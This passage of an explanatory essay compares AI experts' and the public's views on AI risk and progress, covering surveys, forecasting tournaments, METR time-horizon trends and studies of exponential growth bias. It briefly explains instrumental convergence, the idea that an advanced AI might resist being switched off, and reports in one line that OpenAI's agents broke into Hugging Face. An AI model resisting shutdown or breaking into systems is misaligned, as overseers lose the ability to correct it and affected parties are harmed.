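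The 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It had separate categories for worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety problems and human disempowerment. Including them all would raise the share to at most 12 per cent, since some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority, and not everyone in it was thinking of a catastrophe.

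The other researchers may not think extinction very unlikely, since they could name only one worry. A researcher who sees AI-generated lies every day may name misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order. In the latest survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys differ much as measures of concern and salience do in public polls.

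Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method's robustness because of misunderstandings. Wording does affect some of the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey, the median dates for two descriptions of full automation were about 69 years apart. Answers about extinction varied less with wording. In the latest survey, the mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2 per cent, almost the same as for the general version alone. But every version asked for a probability, so this consistency is not evidence against the objection that probabilities are the wrong thing to ask for.

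An open-ended survey question has a different weakness. It produces a list of researchers' main worries, but a government choosing between precautions needs to know whether the chance of extinction is closer to one in ten or one in a million. Probability estimates at least address this, though nobody has shown that AI researchers are good at making them.

### Whether doubters know the arguments

Some researchers may dismiss the risk without having heard the case for it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports, second-hand, that only 21 per cent of the experts in one survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system that books flights and a system that designs bridges could both do more with extra computing power, and neither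 could finish its task if somebody switched it off. An advanced system might therefore resist being switched off even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving. The least worried experts in the survey were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

An expert can know the idea without knowing its name. Worry may also lead to familiarity rather than the reverse, because people who already fear extinction have more reason to read about it. And people can be right to doubt a conclusion without having studied the argument for it, as most astronomers do with astrology. But unlike astrology, the case for extinction risk has persuaded some of the leading scientists in AI. If most of the unworried experts have never considered that case, their lack of worry is weaker evidence that AI is safe.

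Researchers' views on risk also depend on how powerful they expect AI to become. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. About half agreed and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). Researchers who doubt that AI will become so capable therefore often doubt its risks too, although most of those who thought it inevitable still named something else as their main worry.

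In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. They broadly agreed that AI would become better at coding and mathematics until it could develop AI by itself, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

### Why experts are more hopeful

Experts' greater knowledge probably explains part of the gap, especially on questions about what AI will be able to do. About a fifth of the public didn't know whether AI would reduce the number of truck drivers, which experts who follow self-driving vehicles are obviously better placed to judge. But most AI researchers have no special training in how labour markets or schools work, and knowing more about AI didn't reassure them about elections or false information.

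Experts in the Pew Research Center survey were also divided by gender, with 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expecting AI to be good for the country. Both groups work on AI, so professional knowledge in general can't explain the difference, though men and women may specialise in different parts of the field. The high proportion of men among the experts explains little of the gap with the public. Giving men and women equal weight would lower the experts' figure from 56 to about 50 per cent, still nearly three times the public's 17 per cent.

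Experts also have money and careers at stake, but company pay doesn't seem to be the main reason for their optimism. University experts were only somewhat less hopeful than those in private companies, with 55 per cent expecting AI to be good for the country, compared with 63 per cent. University researchers also depend on AI for grants and reputations, so this comparison can't rule out self-interest.

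Where experts work seems to matter more when the question is about the companies themselves. According to McClain and colleagues, 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, almost the same share as among the public, compared with 39 per cent of company experts. Company experts may be more confident because they know more about their employers' precautions, or because they are making excuses for their employers.

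Experts and the public can also both be right about their own lives, because their interests differ. Among experts, 76 per cent expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. A machine-learning engineer whose salary has doubled and an illustrator who has lost her clients could agree on all the facts and still give different answers about whether AI will benefit them.

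Self-selection is harder to measure. People who think AI is useless or harmful seldom make a career of it, so AI experts would be more hopeful than the public even if working in the field had changed nobody's mind. Researchers also choose whether to answer surveys, and only about one in ten of those AI Impacts invited to its latest survey responded. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10 per cent, the share at or above that level would be about 5 per cent instead of 51.

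Nobody has reason to think the bias is that extreme. In 2023, most of the groups that AI Impacts compared responded at similar rates, although the more worried members of each group could still have been more likely to reply. The bias might also run in the other direction. Portfolio notes that the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

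Selection effects can be very large when people choose to attend an event about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event began. The same caution applies to prominent insiders. In September 2026 the non-profit organisation Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented.

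Experts and the public may also have different questions in mind. A radiologist who helps develop a program for reading X-rays may judge it by how many tumours it finds. Her patient may wonder who will be responsible if the program misses a tumour, and whether there will still be a doctor to talk to. They could agree about how accurate the program is and still disagree about whether AI is good for medicine.

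The German study supports this explanation. Petrova reports that a scenario's benefits influenced the experts' overall verdict about three times as strongly as its risks did, whereas risks had much more influence on the public. An expert could therefore see a serious risk in a scenario and still approve of it.

But many people also doubt that AI will deliver the benefits. When Pew Research Center asked whether AI would make people more productive, without mentioning who would gain or lose, experts and the public were 57 points apart. Different readings of "more productive" are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A pollster could find out how much of it comes from different standards by first asking both groups how well AI will do a particular job, and then asking who will be worse off.

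## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Experts and members of the public have both made forecasts about AI for specific dates, and some of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can be checked. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and language, but some famous forecasters expected too much too soon from driverless cars and from AI in hospital work.

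### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends in technology. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another, and made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

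So far 38 of the 172 questions have an answer. Four of them asked how well AI would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
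| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 8.6 per cent happens about one time in twelve, so the experts' Olympiad forecast alone would be weak evidence of a mistake. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the results weren't independent, because the same kind of AI, the large language models behind chatbots, did well on all four tests. The superforecasters probably made one big mistake that affected all four forecasts, which was to underestimate how fast these models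 would improve.

Forecasts for the MATH test quickly went out of date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score by the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent, mostly because of one new system, Minerva. In the tournament's first round, at about the time Minerva appeared, the superforecasters gave AI a one-in-twenty chance of scoring above 55 per cent in 2024. By June 2023 the record was 69.6 per cent, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The AI experts predicted higher scores, but Steinhardt notes that they may have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

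Some forecasts were accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and both results fell near the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, did about as well. Steinhardt had earlier found experts too pessimistic about AI progress, but he based that view on informal conversations. He suspects that experts do better when they must write down numbers and have a little money at stake. It may also be that only the better-informed experts register forecasts. The superforecasters he had commissioned through another platform, Hypermind, did worst, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that they were still underestimating progress in the second year, when the machine-learning researchers had improved.

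More recent forecasts of test scores have been much closer. By early 2025, the small group answering Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* expected it to happen that November. Google DeepMind announced a gold-standard result in July, but with a model that the public could not yet use. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, the typical forecast was nearly right on two difficult tests of research and mathematics and fairly close on two others. It was far off only on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where it underestimated AI by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that some forecasters relied on how hard the exercises looked instead of extending the existing trend.

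The participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Hydrogen plants need land, permits and buyers, whereas an AI company can raise a test score inside its own data centre. Two climate questions can't establish a rule, but the errors are what one would expect if people underestimate progress in software and overestimate progress in construction.

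Across all the questions settled so far, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, so better forecasts on other subjects presumably offset the superforecasters' errors on AI. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, and its typical member would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

The accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The institute found this by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing the groups' estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. Somebody who foresaw the Olympiad result therefore can't cite it as proof of good judgement about extinction, and superforecasters can't cite their general record in support of their lower estimates. However, there were only 38 questions, so luck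 has a large influence on each person's score and could hide a weak correlation.

### What experts and the public expect next

The institute now runs a standing panel, so it can see how the same people revise their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organisations. The panel also includes superforecasters and a sample of the public. The institute weights the public sample's answers to match the population, but many of its members had taken part in earlier studies, so they may be more interested in such questions than most people.

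The panel's experts forecast that 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030 would be "assisted by generative AI", and the public forecast 10 per cent. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces this wording. A person is still working in an assisted hour, so the figures do not measure how much work AI will take over. If AI saved a quarter of the time in each assisted hour, the experts' forecast would amount to a saving of 4.5 per cent of all working time and the public's to 2.5 per cent. The experts expected only 8 per cent of hours to be assisted in 2027, so most of the growth they foresee has yet to come and nobody can score the 2030 forecast yet.

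The panel disagreed much more about the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research group METR measures time horizons on software tasks. Asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert eight hours, the typical expert answered 2030, the typical superforecaster 2028 and the typical member of the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

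When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, the experts' was 3.4 and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, above the public's forecast more than seven months before the end of the year.

The later dates also look cautious. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes

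log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings.

If the horizon doubled every seven months, roughly METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, AI would reach that level early in 2027. The experts' date of mid-2030 implies a doubling about every three years, and the public's date of 2037 implies one about every eight years. A long pause in AI development could slow the trend, and METR might run out of tasks hard enough to measure it. Most panellists probably answered before they could see the Mythos result. Even so, the public's date is hard to defend unless progress nearly stops.

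The public has also changed its mind less than the experts and superforecasters. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and that of the superforecasters, who had been the most surprised by AI in 2022, from 7.50 to 7.89.

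### Early dates and the word "never"

Other polls seem to show that the public expects powerful AI very soon. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, asked Americans when three kinds of AI would exist. The median answer was two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five years for both "human-level" AI and "superintelligence". At the time, Metaculus forecasters, who were answering a question with detailed criteria, put general AI about nine years away.

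The institute deliberately gave no definitions. Someone who had just seen ChatGPT at work may have taken "general" to mean a program that could talk about anything, which nearly existed already. The identical answers for human-level AI and superintelligence also suggest that many respondents did not clearly distinguish the two, although some AI researchers expect the second to follow the first quickly.

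Swedes gave very different answers to more concrete questions. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people in 2024. Of these, 71.6 per cent said AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and 66.1 per cent said it would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. This is some of the most direct evidence of capability scepticism among the public. Many of the same respondents still expected AI to be useful, with 82.6 per cent predicting major medical breakthroughs. However, only a quarter of the people invited took part.

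Of the Swedes surveyed, 28 per cent thought AI would one day do every job, and nearly half of that group expected it within ten years. A pollster who questioned only this group could report that the public expects AI to match human workers in 11 to 15 years, although the typical answer among everyone surveyed was "never".

The public therefore seems to give earlier dates when a survey leaves its terms undefined than when it describes concrete abilities. The same person could tell one pollster that general AI is two years away and another that no machine will ever do a plumber's job, without having changed their mind. But the American and Swedish surveys differed in country and year as well as wording. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

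Experts' forecasts also depend on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be decades after the first. The Swedish question was closer to the occupation version, which may have made respondents more sceptical. Newspapers tend to choose the earlier date, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the results for tasks were far more widely reported than those for occupations. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, so researchers had been surprised as well.

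In 2022, superforecasters gave a 20.5 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that general AI existed. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters from the same tournament put the chance that by 2070 there would be cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy as much, at 13 per cent. They gave a 3.8 per cent chance of AI that would make the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a year. Hadshar, who reported these results with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that as few as five AI experts answered some of the questions about dates, so the experts' figures deserve little weight.

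The panel defines general AI more strictly than most. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The typical expert expects such AI in 2050, if it arrives this century. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that general AI would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends. The two dates are more than 20 years apart, but if Altman had a lower standard in mind, that could explain part of the gap.

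The panel's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would later choose each description as the best match. They first treated the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it moderate. After readers pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

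### Predictions that ran ahead of events

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million cars on the road the following year that could work as driverless taxis. Tesla didn't start a taxi service until June 2025, with a few cars in one city, each carrying an employee. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, was already carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix by 2020, but it has had to expand city by city.

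Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings about AI drew wide attention in 2023, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American hospitals were short of radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI did become good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with older ones and talk to the surgeon.

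The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading AI company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The group expected AI agents to score 85 per cent on a common test of fixing software bugs by the middle of 2025, but the best scored about 75 per cent that summer. When the group reviewed its predictions in early 2026, it judged that the measurable indicators had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Progress was still fast, and a forecast of no change in 2025 would have been less accurate. The group had also presented the scenario as one plausible future, and some of its members expected the main milestones later.

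Forecasts on Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. In October 2022 its users expected general AI in 2040. By December 2023 they expected it in August 2032, and by April 2025 in 2031, but in July 2026 the forecast was October 2032. For a weaker version, a single system that passes several set tests, the forecast moved from 2028 to March 2026 and then back to August 2028. The March 2026 forecast, made in late 2023, proved too early. One of the tests is learning an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which AI companies have little reason to work on, so the forecast could move later even if AI progress doesn't slow.

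These cases are weaker evidence than the tournament. People remember Musk's and Hinton's predictions because they were bold and failed, whereas the institute recorded its participants' forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Musk also had a commercial interest in his prediction, since his company sells cars. The examples show that confident experts can predict advances years too early, but they don't show how often this happens.

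Some sceptical predictions are also now close to being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's own test. This is consistent with the prediction, because the results fit a tie better than a win for AI. Good Judgment, a company whose business is superforecasting, had earlier objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the test's questions had an answer, and that those leaned towards the very near future. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is fair, because being good at predicting next week's figures is different from being good at predicting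 the next decade.

### From test scores to social change

An AI system can beat a benchmark, a standard test of its abilities, years before it changes many people's lives. Researchers build benchmarks from problems whose answers a computer can check. An Olympiad problem comes with everything needed to solve it, and a wrong answer does no harm. At work, a person often has to find out what the problem is, get information from a colleague who is unavailable, and take responsibility for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the sepsis tool shows how much worse a system can perform in a workplace than on a test.

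Reliability also matters more in long projects. Suppose that AI reaches the panel's milestone of 80 per cent success on eight-hour tasks, and that a firm gives it a project of five such tasks, each of which depends on the one before. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing the project successfully is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about one in three.

For the whole project to succeed 95 per cent of the time, the system would have to complete each task about 99 per cent of the time. A person could check every step, but this would take up some of the hours the firm hoped to save. The firm may still find it worthwhile, especially if checking is quick. But the milestone wouldn't mean that AI could replace an employee for a week.

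The forecasters of 2022 could be badly wrong about AI's results on mathematics tests and still be right to expect slow economic change. Members of the public who expect AI to assist with only 10 per cent of working hours by 2030 may be closer than the experts, even if they are wrong by years about what AI can do. Slow adoption is also poor evidence that the test scores overstated AI's abilities. Waymo's cars, for example, could drive themselves around Phoenix long before most Americans could hail one.

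The delay is shortest where users don't need permission and can tolerate failure. A hospital must satisfy regulators and can't accept a system that is wrong one time in five, but a hacker can try a hundred computers and needs to get into only one. Hacking was also where forecasters most underestimated AI in 2025, and the following summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

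## Laboratory studies of exponential growth and unwelcome conclusions

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people might underestimate AI. People may misjudge how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, or they may see where the growth leads but refuse to believe it because they don't like it. Experiments support both as general tendencies in human judgement, but few have been about AI, and those few leave room for other explanations.

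### Numbers that keep multiplying

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. They asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that. Researchers call this tendency exponential growth bias.

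Wagenaar and Sagaria also described the mistake with a formula. Suppose a quantity grows as

*y* = *e*<sup>*bx*</sup>,

where *x* is the number of years and *b* sets the speed. The quantity then multiplies by *e*<sup>*b*</sup> each year, but people continue the series as if it multiplied by only *αe*<sup>*βb*</sup>. For someone with no bias, *α* and *β* would both be 1. As Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarised the results, *α* was 1 or slightly higher, but *β* was typically below 0.2. In the pollution example *b* is 1. A person with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2 would multiply the index by about 1.22 a year and get from 148 to about 400.

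The formula has a flaw, which the economists Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, pointed out. It implies that people go wrong even in the first year, before there is any interest on interest, yet three quarters of their participants got the first year exactly right. They assumed instead that people let only a share *s* of the interest compound and treat the rest as simple interest. One dollar at an interest rate *i* then seems to grow in *T* years to

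(1 + *si*)<sup>*T*</sup> + (1 − *s*)*iT*.

The parameter *s* measures how fully a person accounts for compounding, where 1 means they get the correct answer and 0 means they expect growth in a straight line. At 10 per cent a year, $100 becomes $673 after 20 years. Someone with an *s* of 0.6, the median in Levy and Tasoff's representative sample of Americans, would expect $401. About a third of the sample had an *s* of 0 and would expect $300. Levy and Tasoff paid people for accuracy and did not stop them using calculators, but 96 per cent still underestimated compound growth. Neither education nor seeing a graph made a difference.

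The bias also seems to matter outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. In an earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, they reported that when a loan's repayments implied an annual interest rate of 50 per cent, the typical consumer underestimated the rate by about 30 percentage points. Saving could also reduce the bias by giving people more practice with compound interest, which would explain part of the link between the two.

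A question about a savings account has a right answer because the bank promises to keep applying its interest rate. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had no assurance that pollution would keep growing at the same rate. Pollution that rose nearly 150-fold every five years would soon make a country unliveable, and people would probably act to reduce it. A participant who answered 1,000 may have been making a sensible guess about pollution rather than failing to continue a sequence. The same ambiguity affects every attempt to apply this research to AI, because there is no guarantee that AI will keep improving at a constant rate.

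### Correcting the bias during the pandemic

In March 2020, when known coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days, the psychologists Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested whether people's understanding of this growth affected their politics. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports three studies of Americans recruited online. In one, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses formed nearly a straight line. Conservatives made this mistake more than liberals did.

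In another study, the psychologists told a randomly chosen half of the participants that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that cases double every three days. This group made better guesses and supported social distancing more. But the instruction also told them how fast cases were growing, and that news alone could have alarmed them.

The remaining study avoids this problem. Participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them made the estimate in three-day steps, which makes the repeated doubling obvious. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of the other half, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Chance alone would produce a difference in support at least that large about one time in 40, so the result needed confirmation. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval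 of Anti-Corona Measures*, a German research note, provides some. It also reports that short explanations reduced the bias and so increased approval of distancing.

The corrected participants were not necessarily better forecasters. Doubling every three days for 15 days means multiplying by 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. In the 15 days after 25 March, confirmed American cases rose only about sevenfold, partly because people stayed at home. Someone who did the calculation correctly and treated the result as a prediction would have overestimated cases by a factor of more than four. The calculation was still useful because it showed what would happen if nobody acted.

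The way growth is presented also affects how badly people misjudge it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described an outbreak that would grow from 974 infections to nearly a million in 30 days. When participants were told that infections grew by 26 per cent a day, 90 per cent guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When they were told that infections doubled every three days, which is almost the same speed, 67 per cent guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested graphs in an experiment with 122 participants during the pandemic. People underestimated growth most when they saw it on an ordinary scale, and came much closer on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

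METR reports AI progress as a doubling time and draws its best-known chart on a logarithmic scale, so its readers see this progress in the forms least likely to mislead them. Most people instead learn about AI from occasional news stories or from using a chatbot.

### The time horizon of AI on two scales

METR's figures can show what a straight-line habit would do to a forecast of AI. At a 50 per cent success rate, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023, and 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 713 days later, on 24 February 2025. Suppose someone used these two results to predict the time horizon of the best system 346 days after that, in early February 2026. If the horizon kept gaining the same number of minutes per day, it would reach

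60 + 56.5 × (346 / 713) ≈ 87 minutes.

But between the two releases the horizon had multiplied by about 17, which is 4.1 doublings, or one every 174 days. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach

60 × 2<sup>346/174</sup> ≈ 240 minutes.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, was about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. The straight line was too low by a factor of eight and the constant doubling by a factor of three. METR had changed its method in the meantime, so the results are not perfectly comparable, but a correction it made in March 2026 lowered the scores of recent models by up to a fifth, so that correction can't explain the high result. Estimates of this length are also imprecise, because METR has few tasks that take a person so long. Even allowing for a large error, the straight line would still be far too low, though the result could be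 closer to the 240 minutes given by constant doubling.

People who think in straight lines may underestimate AI in cases like this example, but other measures of AI progress do rise in a straight line. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, and in September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Someone who expected the same gain each year would have forecast the index well.

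The two measures are consistent. If a time horizon *H* doubles every *d* days, its logarithm, log₂ *H*, rises by 1 every *d* days, so the same progress is exponential in minutes and linear in doublings. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends partly on the units, and nobody has shown that any one unit measures how capable AI really is. Minutes, unlike points on an index, mean something to an employer deciding whether to give a system an hour's work or a day's, but a longer task isn't proportionally more valuable or dangerous.

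Some writers move too quickly from exponential growth to claims about AI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function, and treats this as a reason why people fail to grasp the danger of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the length of tasks AI systems can finish doubles every seven months, which means it more than triples every year, and concludes that the systems become "over three times more capable each year". But a system that can finish a task three times as long isn't three times as capable in any agreed sense. The paper does add that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

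The trend may also follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first but slows after its inflection point and eventually levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a firm forecast of their own. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR's later figure of at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, are hard to reconcile with a slowdown that had already begun. But their general point still holds, because a few years of data can fit several curves that later diverge widely.

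Exponential growth bias also fails to explain some public forecasts that look like good examples of it. The public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the horizon at 80 per cent success to double from 1.5 to 3 hours between April and December 2026, but not to reach 8 hours until 2037. Even someone who extended the expected 2026 rise in a straight line would have predicted 8 hours in the spring of 2029, eight years earlier than the public did. Respondents may have expected progress to slow sharply, or may have answered each question without thinking about the other.

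### Guesses about AI and guesses about money

Nathan Meikle set out to test the link with AI directly in *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), his doctoral dissertation in business at the University of Utah. The dissertation reports six studies of Americans he recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He paid them between 10 and 30 cents each.

In September 2017, he asked 213 people in what year computers or robots would be able to do, or had already done, each of 12 tasks. By his account, computers had already done four of the tasks.

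| Task | Median answer | Year Meikle gives | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2020 | 2015 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 2016 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2020 | 2017 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 | 5% |

Most participants therefore gave future dates for achievements that had already happened. Meikle attributes this to exponential growth bias, but not knowing the news explains it at least as well, because people can't work out from a growth rate whether something has already happened. The poker program Libratus had beaten four professionals earlier that year. Somebody who had read about it would have answered correctly without any intuition for exponential growth, and a mathematician who had missed the story might well have said 2020.

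Some participants may also have been right to disagree. Meikle's main example of AI in cancer care was IBM's Watson. According to a television report, it had picked the same treatments as doctors in 99 per cent of cases. But choosing a treatment after doctors have identified the cancer is a different task from identifying it.

In another study, Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without a calculator, how much $1 in a bank would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10 per cent interest, 61 per cent guessed too low for 20 years and 79 per cent for 40. The median error for 20 years was $3.73, which is the error a person makes by adding ten cents a year and getting $3 instead of $6.73. At 100 per cent interest, where the dollar doubles every year, 92 per cent guessed too low for 20 years and 95 per cent for 40. The errors in dollars became enormous at higher rates, as would be expected when the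 correct answer after 40 doublings is $1.1 trillion.

These results confirm that people underestimate compound growth, but this was measured separately from their knowledge of AI. A better test would give the same people both sets of questions and a quiz about recent AI news, then check whether their answers about money or their quiz scores better predicted their beliefs about AI.

Meikle also expected ordinary people to predict later dates than experts for powerful AI, but they didn't. He asked each of 388 people one of two questions that researchers had earlier put to AI specialists. One was when machines would be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical human. The participants' median date was 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2055 for a 90 per cent chance, while the experts' dates were 2045 and 2075. The other was when a computer would be able to pass for a human through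 an hour of typed conversation. For a 50 per cent chance of this, the participants' date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, before much of the recent progress, so the two groups had different information. But if a strong bias against fast progress affected ordinary people's forecasts of AI, it should have shown here, and in forecasting tournaments since then, specialists have underestimated AI too.

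Later events have undermined another of the dissertation's comparisons. Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would cover 90 per cent of the miles driven in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. He contrasted this with the view of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who told him that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030 and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. In 2026, self-driving cars still cover only a tiny fraction of those miles.

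### When the forecast ends badly

Meikle's other three studies were about motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. In one of them, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and then how fast computers were improving each year. He calculated what their answers implied after 50 years and asked how much they agreed with the result, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50 per cent a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

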